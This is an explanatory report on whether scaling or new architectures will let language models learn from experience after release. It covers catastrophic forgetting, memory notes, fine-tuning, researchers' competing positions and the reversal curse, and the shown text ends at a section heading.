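# Can scaling close the gaps in how AI systems learn from experience, or is a new architecture needed?

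## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from experience, and what counts as a new architecture?

Every modern chatbot and coding assistant is built around a large language model, a program that predicts text. The model acquires nearly everything it knows during training, when an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights. The adjusting stops once the developer releases the model, so its conversations with users don't change the weights. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from a stream of experience while retaining what was learned before. People do this all their lives, but released models mostly don't. Some researchers expect larger models and better training to close this gap, while others think the network needs a new design. Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a new design.

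### Weights, training and the transformer

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights start out random. In training, the network receives an input, and a program measures how far the output is from the desired one, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing that direction.

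Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, mainly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

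Most current models use a design called the transformer, a stack of two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers let the model draw on the other words in its context window, the text it can read at once, as it processes each word. Feed-forward layers then pass the result for each word through large grids of weights. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in these grids, which is why *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a method for turning context into memory, writes only to the feed-forward layers.

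Attention makes in-context learning possible. A model shown three examples of an unfamiliar notation will often continue it correctly, though none of its weights have changed. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes attention and feed-forward layers as opposite extremes of speed, because attention adapts to each new word at once but keeps nothing when the text is gone, while feed-forward weights keep what they learned in training but never adapt during use. The standard design has no way to move information from the context window into the weights.

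### Where Monday's correction can go

Suppose on Monday a developer asks a coding agent (a language model with software that lets it edit files and run commands) to fix a bug. The agent runs the project's tests against the live database. The developer tells it that tests must always use the test database, and the agent complies for the rest of the session.

At this point the correction is a line of text in the context window, and it is lost when the session closes. It may be lost sooner in a long session, because the software may make room by replacing early text with a summary, which is called compaction, and the summary may leave the correction out.

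A notes file can preserve the correction between sessions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts each session of its coding agent with a fresh context window, then loads instructions written by the user and notes Claude has written from the user's corrections. The user's file is added as a user message just after the developer's standing instructions. On Tuesday, the correction is therefore in the context again as text, and the model may or may not act on it. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from a firm called The Memory Company, describes a more elaborate system that distils each episode into short rules, keeps them in an external store and retrieves the relevant ones later. The software that manages these notes and controls what the model sees, keeps and can do is called the harness.

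Finally, Monday's correction can go into a later training run. Someone collects it along with thousands of others and trains on them, and the next version of the model behaves differently without needing to read a note. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory sells this as a service in which a customer connects an open model to its own applications, and the platform gathers data on how well the model does and retrains it automatically.

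Consolidation means turning what happened in use into a lasting change that improves later behaviour, and in that broad sense both the notes file and the training run qualify. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the improvement must survive without the text. Their consolidation rate is

(score after the update, without the text − score before) ÷ (score with the text − score before).

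If an agent gets 20 of 100 test tasks right unaided, 80 with the correction in view, and 68 after an update with the correction removed, its consolidation rate is 48/60, or 80%. This is the gain after the update divided by the gain with the correction in view. The second gain also helps distinguish a memory problem from a lack of ability. If it is large, the model can use the correction but has failed to keep it. If the model does badly with or without the correction, it may lack the ability, and better memory won't supply that. The retention rate is performance on unrelated tasks after the update divided by performance before it.

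There are several reasons not to write the correction into the weights on Monday night. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives the usual one, that continual updates are costly and complex. Providers also run many users' requests through one shared copy of the weights, and they would lose the savings from sharing if each user had a private copy. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication *Transformer*, warns that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

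In one research exception, in November 2026, a team from six US universities let an open model with 27 billion weights edit them directly, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

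### Catastrophic forgetting

The oldest obstacle to updating a network's weights while it is in use is that new learning can destroy old learning. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this with a small network. They trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

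People also forget when they learn conflicting material, but much less than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. In a classic experiment, volunteers learn a list of word pairs (locomotive–dishtowel) and then a second list with the same first words and new partners (locomotive–banana). When they have learned the second list as well as they are going to, they can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single item of the second right.

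Networks forget earlier tasks because they store everything in the same weights. Training on the first task finds weights that work for it. Training on the second changes those weights to reduce the second task's errors, and because the first task is no longer being presented, no error signal pulls them back. French describes "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights destroys earlier learning. Some of the loss is less severe than it looks, because a network that fails every old question can sometimes relearn the answers very quickly, but later work found many cases of more lasting forgetting. Shared weights are also the reason a network generalises, since what it learns about robins carries over to sparrows through the weights that both use.

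Any memory system faces some version of this conflict between stability and plasticity, because it must take in new material without damaging the old. Most of the early remedies reduced forgetting by making the network's internal patterns overlap less, but this also made the network generalise less well.

Today's argument already appeared in this literature. In 1990 the researcher Chris Kortge blamed the backpropagation learning rule, not the architecture. In 1993 McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning in a domain with plenty of regular structure if they first trained the network on random samples from that domain. People who hope that large-scale pretraining will cure forgetting are hoping for the same effect at a much larger scale.

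### Two memory systems in the brain

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, asked why brains can learn new things without losing old knowledge. They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they drilled the penguin facts alone, the network learned them fast but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, learning took much longer but did almost no damage to what the network had already learned. Slow, interleaved practice protects old knowledge, but an animal often has to learn from something that happens only once.

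They answer that the brain has two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, records an episode quickly, in sparse patterns that overlap little. It later replays the episode to the neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, during recall, rest and sleep. Each replay changes the connections in the neocortex only slightly. The hippocampus thus trains the neocortex on new episodes mixed with old ones.

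Much of the evidence comes from brain damage. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides of his brain, the patient known as H.M. could form almost no new memories of events. He had also lost his memories of the weeks or months before the operation, but kept older ones. Animal studies give better evidence of the transfer itself. Rats that received hippocampal damage within a day of an experience later performed at chance on a test of it, while rats that received the damage later did much better. If the memory had only faded, the pattern would have been the opposite, so the memory must have changed its form or location in the meantime. In 1995, the evidence for the replay step was weaker. Researchers had recorded replay in the hippocampus of sleeping rats, but had little direct evidence of its effect on the neocortex. The theory still has critics.

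Language models have a similar split, in which context and notes change quickly and weights change slowly, but they lack replay. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) describes existing models in much the same way, as unable to transfer what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent with a long-term memory for rapid learning and a core model that occasionally trains on replayed memories. The brain is evidence that such a division of labour can work, but not that a machine needs one, let alone that the division has to be inside the network.

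### Scale, training and architecture

Scaling means adding parameters, training data and computing power without changing the model's design. Its advocates hope that a big enough model can add new knowledge without losing the old, or can learn so well from context that its weights don't need to change.

Better post-training and better harnesses also leave the model's design unchanged. Post-training changes what the model trains on and how, while the harness changes what text it sees. A system can still forget when only its harness changes, although *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) says that such changes avoid the risk of catastrophic forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a method called GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions without changing its weights. GEPA improved performance on a set of financial questions by almost 40%, then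 lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) accordingly makes retention part of its definition, so whatever worked reliably before an update to the harness must still work after it.

A change to a model is architectural if it alters which parts of the model can hold lasting state, or the built-in rule for updating that state. Several of the leading proposals are borderline cases under this definition.

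A notes file is clearly not a new architecture, because the lasting state is on a disk and the model that reads it is unchanged. Even here the term is not used consistently, since *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls the harness the agent's "operational architecture".

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of weights W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. With a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A provider could train one such addition per user every night, so Monday's correction would be in the weights on Tuesday. This would still be post-training, because an outside procedure changes the weights and the addition merges into the ordinary grid. One variant of *Cortex* is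 harder to classify. It adds new channels to the feed-forward layers, and these fold into a standard layer that is slightly wider than before. It still holds memory in the same kind of part and writes to it in the same way, so it isn't a new architecture by this definition. Someone could fairly argue, though, that a network that grows with each lesson no longer has its original design.

Test-time training runs a training step on the text the model is reading. When an outside program does this to an ordinary transformer, only the timing of training changes. The architecture changes if the designers build the update into the network, so that reading rewrites some of its weights by a fixed rule. Published classifications differ. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* classifies one test-time training method, In-place TTT, as architectural, whereas Dorovatas and colleagues group test-time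 training with traditional continual learning, as another way of updating the core model. Under either classification, In-place TTT resets its weights after every input, so they retain nothing from one input to the next.

Adding a memory layer is the clearest case of architectural change. Google's Titans design places a small network inside a larger one, and only the small network's weights change during use. Dorovatas and colleagues object that continually updating a separate memory network just moves the problem of forgetting into that network.

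The sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues shows how the meaning of "architecture" can shift. During an offline phase, the model opens up dormant blocks of parameters and trains them on what it recently took in. Google describes this as working within a fixed architecture, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The architecture is fixed in the sense that the model doesn't redesign itself. But this report counts the method as an architectural change because it adds places for lasting state, and a built-in schedule for filling them, that an ordinary transformer lacks.

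Nested Learning, earlier work from the same group, goes further and treats an architecture as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. On that view, a transformer with a nightly LoRA update already has an extra, slow level, so whether it counts as a new architecture is a matter of degree. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that updating weights during use blurs the distinction between pretraining and inference (running the finished model). So someone who predicts that scale and nightly fine-tuning will be enough can have nearly the same machine in mind as someone who predicts that models need a new architecture with slow weights.

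### Four deficits

Any remedy has to deal with failures that show up in behaviour. A model may be able to state a fact but fail to use it. For example, after training on Monday's correction, it can state the rule about the test database when asked and still write a script that opens the live one. The model may also forget, meaning that training on the rule makes it worse at something it used to do well.

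An AI system may also gain little from practice and handle the fiftieth bug in a project hardly better than the first. The usual measure is the learning gain, which is the system's score with earlier experience minus its score without it. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised one model's success rate on three-step tasks in an email application from 32.4% to 46.5%. That is a learning gain of about 14 points, though most attempts still failed.

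The last deficit is unreliable execution, where a model can do each step but fails partway through a sequence of them. In the same experiments, a smaller model fine-tuned on a stronger agent's successful runs completed 60% of one-step tasks, 40% of three-step tasks, 20% of five-step tasks and 6.7% of ten-step tasks. The two models have roughly 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so it is unclear from these figures whether the limit comes from the transformer architecture or from the models' size.

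## Who thinks scaling is enough, who does not, and how good are their arguments?

Both sides agree that a released model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but they disagree about how much this matters. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a model may be able to learn a job from the text in its context window. His critics think some learning has to change the weights, and several think this will take a different kind of system.

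### The case that scaling is enough

In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. By February 2026 Amodei doubted that the problem needed solving. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and a context window of a million tokens (word fragments) may already be enough, and that lengthening the window is an engineering problem. He told another interviewer that month that leaving out continual learning might be a way to make AI systems safe.

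Amodei's position fits his company's short timeline, which left little time to invent a new architecture. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research recounts.

The fullest statement of the reasoning comes from a critic. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from 2026, sets out the optimists' case roughly like this:

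1. Models learn very inefficiently in training, perhaps a millionth as much per example as people do. But the developer pays that cost once and spreads it over billions of sessions.
2. For the user, what counts is how well the model learns within a session, and reinforcement learning on more tasks keeps improving that.
3. Context windows will grow until they can hold the six months of experience that a new employee needs to become productive.
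4. So a model can learn a job without any change to its weights.

Patel replies mainly to the second premise. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks he calls "grindable", where a computer can check the result, reset the task and run it thousands of times. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout. He thinks this is one reason progress on computer use has been slower than on coding. Nobody can rerun an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times either. The optimists need skill on repeatable tasks to carry over to unrepeatable ones, and Patel grants that whether it does is an open empirical question. He also doubts the third premise, because a context that grows with every lesson from every user becomes too large to keep.

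Some people make weaker claims that are easier to defend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that models would still transform the world even if they stayed near their level at the time and never gained continual learning. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Both could be right even if models never learn as well as people do. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI makes the stronger claim that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

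### Workers who improve over months

Patel (2025) gives the best-known statement of the opposite view. His June 2025 essay argues that people are useful at work mainly because they get better at it, by building up context, studying their failures and picking up small efficiencies. Language models don't do this, and he thinks no amount of prompt-writing makes up for it. He concludes that if AI progress had stopped that month, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

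He bases this on his own experience of spending over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays, after which he rated the models 5 out of 10. When he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay himself, the model picked up his taste and began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had picked up when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away at her first mistake and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never played and could not play Charlie Parker from instructions alone, however good they were.

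The saxophone analogy is weaker than it looks, because the next student in the story is a complete beginner, while a pretrained model already has broad skill and needs notes only on what is special about the job. Much office work is also easier to put into words than breath control. But Patel's own example still holds, because his editors learned many small things about his audience that he could probably never have written down.

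Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the best reply below the essay. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree and says both are improving. He suspects that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcasting problem, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. If Greenblatt is right, the deficit Patel found is real, but better post-training would fix it. Patel leaves room for this, since he offered an even bet that AI would learn white-collar work as well as a person by 2032, without saying how it would.

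In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument from the behaviour of the AI companies, which pay for training environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser. He argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He takes the spending as a sign that the companies expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

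He considers the obvious answer, that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browser use but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. One of his examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, given how her own laboratory prepares its slides. A training pipeline for each such task wouldn't be worth building. This is a good point about jobs, but it doesn't support the inference about what the companies believe, because a company that expected a breakthrough in two years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now.

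A commenter below the December essay suggested that the relevant learner might be the company's whole fleet of models. The fleet could detect a missing skill, build practice environments and retrain itself. It might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The commenter conceded that this fails for something like winning a war, which nobody can attempt a thousand times in parallel.

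### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Pretraining is a form of imitation, because the model learns to predict what people wrote. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this can't produce an open-ended learner, however large the model. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), reasons in three steps:

1. A system that really learns changes its own weights, over millions of small steps.
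2. A model that has been trained to imitate such a system has fixed weights. It must reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads.
3. To produce each new token, the model passes its text once through a fixed stack of layers, and this is too few steps to build up a tower of new concepts from nothing.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model on data that contains no linear algebra, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A human student's brain would change over weeks of studying the early chapters until she could understand the later ones, but the model has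 to start from its first layer at every token.

One commenter replied that each token a model writes feeds back into its first layer, so a long chain of reasoning can contain far more steps than the model has layers. The model could work out what a matrix is and write itself a good explanation, and the stored activations for that passage would then do the same job as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the model's notes are no different from more textbook text, so if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to this model in one pass through its layers, its own notes can't either.

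The exchange did not settle the question. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but said that reinforcement learning might teach a later model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Another participant found Byrnes's case convincing, but asked whether a small architectural change, letting the first layer see the last layer's output for the previous token, would be enough to overcome it. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it.

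Byrnes also supported his prediction by observing that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames in mathematics. This is now weak evidence because language models have reached new mathematical insights, though a model can do that by combining concepts it learned in pretraining.

He allows that a program that gathers data and keeps retraining a language model on it might learn continually, though he would attribute the learning to the retraining program and not to imitation. So even if every step of his argument is sound, it is a case against relying on context and notes, not against nightly fine-tuning of an ordinary transformer.

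### A world too big to learn in advance

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has the most thorough objection to current practice. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation, and they conclude that the agent has to keep updating its approximations for as long as it acts.

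The premise seems right. A bigger model is still tiny next to the world, so scaling does not remove the problem. The premise also explains why Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", since a simulator leaves out most of the world too. But it follows only that something must keep updating, not that the weights must, or how often. A notes file is an updated approximation of the world, and so is a model that its developer retrains every week. Replying to Patel's June essay, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* described regular retraining of this kind, with fine-tuning runs on real work every week and eventually every day, until something more elegant replaces them. To rule out this approach, Sutton and Javed would have to show that useful facts change faster than a developer can retrain, or that each agent needs to learn things that are no use to the others. The second seems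 plausible for many jobs.

Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. At the National University of Singapore he predicted that people would one day see them as a "momentary fixation", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, but he also said that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms can't learn continually either. His proposed replacement is OaK, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes as an agent in which every component learns all the time, each weight has its own learned step size (how far it moves at each update), and new abstractions keep forming. OaK is an architectural change because the rule for changing the weights is part of the agent.

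He is more optimistic about forgetting than many people who work on language models. He calls it "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. So his complaint is about how networks learn and what they learn from, not about neural networks themselves. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

### Observation, action and a controller

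In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik agree with Sutton that deployed models learn essentially nothing, but they look to child development for the remedy. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long argued that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI.

They divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they become attuned to the sounds of their native language. It works well with large amounts of data but can't choose what to observe and has difficulty telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions but needs many attempts. A's predictions let B plan instead of trying things blindly, and B's actions collect better data for A. Developers of language models already use both, A in pretraining and then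 B in reinforcement learning, but human engineers fix the order and choose the data.

The missing part is System M, which would take over from the engineers. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and use them to decide when the agent should explore, when it should imitate someone, and when it should replay old episodes from memory. M itself would stay fixed throughout the agent's life. A simulated evolution would design it, in two nested loops. In the inner loop an agent lives and learns:

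(A, B at the next step) = Update(M, A, B, environment).

In the outer loop, a program adjusts the "genes" that specify M and the starting states of A and B, so that agents do better over whole lifetimes. The designers would write only the environments and the measure of success.

Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs millions of simulated lives, because an entire life is one data point in the outer loop. They offer a blueprint without experiments to support it, and they think fully autonomous learners with broad scope are "probably decades away".

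Dupoux and colleagues argue that real environments always contain cases that training didn't cover, and that only a system that directs its own learning can adapt to them without human experts. The second premise is the weak one, because engineering teams do much of what they want from System M, and ordinary software or a language model might do it from outside the network. The self-managing fleet in the comments on Patel's essay would have something like a System M without a new architecture. Dupoux and colleagues would probably answer that such a fleet still can't learn as a toddler does, from a few attempts in one place. But that ability depends on how much a system learns from each example, which a controller that directs the data doesn't by itself improve.

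### One or two missing ideas

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He said in 2026 that existing techniques might scale all the way to human-level AI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He didn't say the missing ideas would be architectural, and a new training method would also count.

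Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more doubtful that scaling is enough. In November 2025 he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said a new age of research would follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). After some readers took him to mean that scaling was finished, he clarified that it would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

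Sutskever's premise is hard to dispute, since models read far more than any person and still need more examples to learn a new skill. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei granted that why models don't learn as people do is an interesting puzzle, but thought it probably makes no practical difference. His view is reasonable for skills that millions of users share, but less convincing for a skill that one laboratory needs, because the developer has few examples and few users to share the cost.

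Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major update to the algorithms behind language models and thinks continual learning is three to five big papers away. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, is more torn. He thinks scale and pretraining have already done much to reduce forgetting, and that models are now weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier. He suggests that notes, retrieval and training a model on what it worked out in context might be enough if combined well, because cost often holds such combinations back. But he also suggests that the hard boundary between the context window and the weights might itself be the problem.

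### Do machines need two memory systems because brains have them?

In the brain, the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly. Some people conclude from this that a language model can't learn continually without something to do the job of the hippocampus. A January 2026 article in *Transformer* makes this argument, likening a language model to a neocortex on its own.

The way language models are trained gives some reason to doubt that a model needs a hippocampus-like part to retain what it learned earlier. Lampinen points out that language models have no such part, yet pretraining followed by several stages of post-training works, which it wouldn't if each stage wiped out the one before.

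The missing replay step also doesn't have to be inside the network. An outside program could train the model overnight on its notes and recent sessions, which would reproduce the brain's division of labour without its anatomy.

People also draw opposite conclusions from how the brain learns. *Transformer*'s article stresses that the brain keeps fast and slow learning apart. Patel argues that people have no separation between parameters and activations, so models should update their weights. Lampinen's account suggests why both descriptions seem right. The brain has distinct memory systems, but their timescales overlap. Connections between neurons change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime, and episodic memory can work within a minute or over years. If the brain is a guide at all, it may be a better argument for learning at many overlapping speeds than for having two separate stores.

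Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, raises a more basic doubt in *Transformer* about whether people are better learners than AI systems in general. Evolution may just have given people biases that help them learn the things that matter in a human life, such as faces and social decisions, but are little help in predicting how a protein folds.

### Does scaling's record favour more scaling?

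Optimists also argue from history. Critics said language needed special machinery for grammar, meaning and reasoning, but larger models trained on more data overcame one obstacle after another. In-context learning is the most relevant case, because OpenAI's GPT-3 could do it although no one had designed a module for it. Continual learning may arrive the same way.

Scaling's track record is evidence for the optimists, though less direct than they suppose. Sceptics who announced the end of scaling in earlier years were wrong, and in mid-2026 *Transformer* found little hard evidence that it would stop working soon.

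The optimists still need a scaling curve for learning after release. The well-known curves show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows, but the weights are frozen during that test, so the curves don't measure how much a model would retain from a month at work. In December 2025 Patel complained that people were using the prestige of these curves to support claims about reinforcement learning, which had no well-fitted public trend. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Models have improved a great deal since then, so Ord's figure should not be read as a limit on progress.

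Another difficulty is that some successes credited to scale also needed new methods. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came about two years after GPT-4. It was still a language model, but it depended on a method for using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This history is better evidence that researchers can do without a new architecture than that they can do without new ideas, so it supports Hassabis's view at least as well as Amodei's.

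Both sides cite "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which Sutton argues that general methods that take advantage of more computing power usually beat methods that rely on researchers' own understanding. Optimists see language models as the best example yet, since a simple training objective and enormous amounts of computation outperformed decades of hand-written linguistic rules. They can use the same argument against designing a memory system by hand.

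Sutton does not read his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as support for scaling language models. The essay also asks for agents that can discover things for themselves instead of containing what people have discovered, and a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from human text. His interview with Patel covers this point under the heading "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled". Current post-training gives his reading some support, because companies spend billions on examples written by doctors and PhDs. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares this practice to the expert systems of the past, which ran on rules taken from specialists.

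The two sides disagree about whether human text counts as data, which the essay favours, or as built-in human knowledge, which it warns against. The essay can't settle this because it compares methods by how they improve with more computation, and no one has yet scaled an agent of Sutton's kind far enough to compare.

### How the forecast for 2026 has turned out

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if a solution means that released models keep what they learn in their weights. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes language models as "mostly static artifacts" once deployed. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described working continual learning as a future development, and complained that models had to leave themselves notes from session to session. In the November experiment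 in which an open model edited its own weights, every session started from the original weights.

Douglas could defend himself by saying that "satisfying" has no agreed test. Someone who counts a good notes system and a long context as continual learning can say that 2026 brought much of what he promised. ImprintBench, the benchmark in the ICML paper, sets a much stricter standard. It tests whether a system can give up outdated beliefs, combine a new fact with older knowledge, and bring up that fact when it is only implicitly relevant.

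In December 2025, Patel made a more cautious forecast. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. A missed deadline is also weak evidence about architecture, because Douglas could have been wrong about the date and still right that no new design is needed.

### What each position predicts

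Few of these people made an explicit forecast about every deficit, so several entries give what their arguments imply.

| Position | Forgetting | Gains from practice | Reliability | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough (Amodei, Douglas, Lambert) | Matters little while lessons stay in context or notes | Grow as models learn better from longer contexts | Rises with more reinforcement learning | Not needed |
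| Perhaps one or two ideas missing (Hassabis) | May need a new method | Improve, perhaps not to human level | Keeps rising | About even odds of needing a big idea, not necessarily an architecture |
| Learning on the job is missing (Patel) | Developers must overcome it, because lessons have to reach the weights | Stay weak at first; even odds of human level by 2032 | Rises fastest on tasks a computer can replay | Some way to update weights from use |
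| Imitation can't teach learning (Byrnes) | No clear prediction | Fail when a field needs many new concepts | Falls in unfamiliar, interconnected work | A learning process that changes the weights |
| Agents must learn from experience (Sutton, Javed) | Curable with the right algorithm | Stay weak until agents learn as they act | Falls as the world departs from the training data | Needed: every part keeps learning |
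| Learning needs a controller (Dupoux and colleagues) | Replay from an episodic memory helps | Stay weak until agents choose their own data | Unpredictable in new conditions | Needed, and probably decades away in full |

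## What happens when a new fact is trained into a model's weights?

Patel, Byrnes and Sutton think some learning has to change a model's weights, and the simplest case is adding a single fact. A developer can already fine-tune a model on one sentence, and the model will then usually repeat that sentence when asked. It is much worse at drawing conclusions from the fact, and it may stop stating the fact after the developer trains it on a few more.

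### What next-token training rewards

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Training on a sentence changes the weights to raise the probability of each word given the words before it. For the invented fact "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", these probabilities include that of the title after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", but not that of "Uriah Hawthorne" after "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" So the sentence directly trains the model to produce the title from the name, but not the name from the title, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains.

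Training on the sentence doesn't teach the model to draw conclusions that need a second fact either, such as the nationality of the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. If the model can draw such a conclusion, that ability is a by-product of how its weights happen to store the two facts.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a fact in one order can fail almost completely to recall it in the reverse order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictitious celebrities, with 30 wordings of each. When the training statements put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts in the same order, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts that gave the name. When the training statements put the name first, a prompt with the description made the correct name no more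 probable than a random one. The result was the same at every model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what text GPT-4 had trained on. However, a model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context window.

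"The Reversal Curse" suggests that an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update only reduces the error in predicting B from A.

Later work supports the view that the training objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained on every text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact. Their models did far better at reversals.

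These methods may teach a model the reverse of a fact as a second fact, without giving it a single concept that it can use both ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that a model can reverse a fact only if training has made it predict the missing name. The model also seems to store the two directions as separate entries.

### Many wordings of one fact

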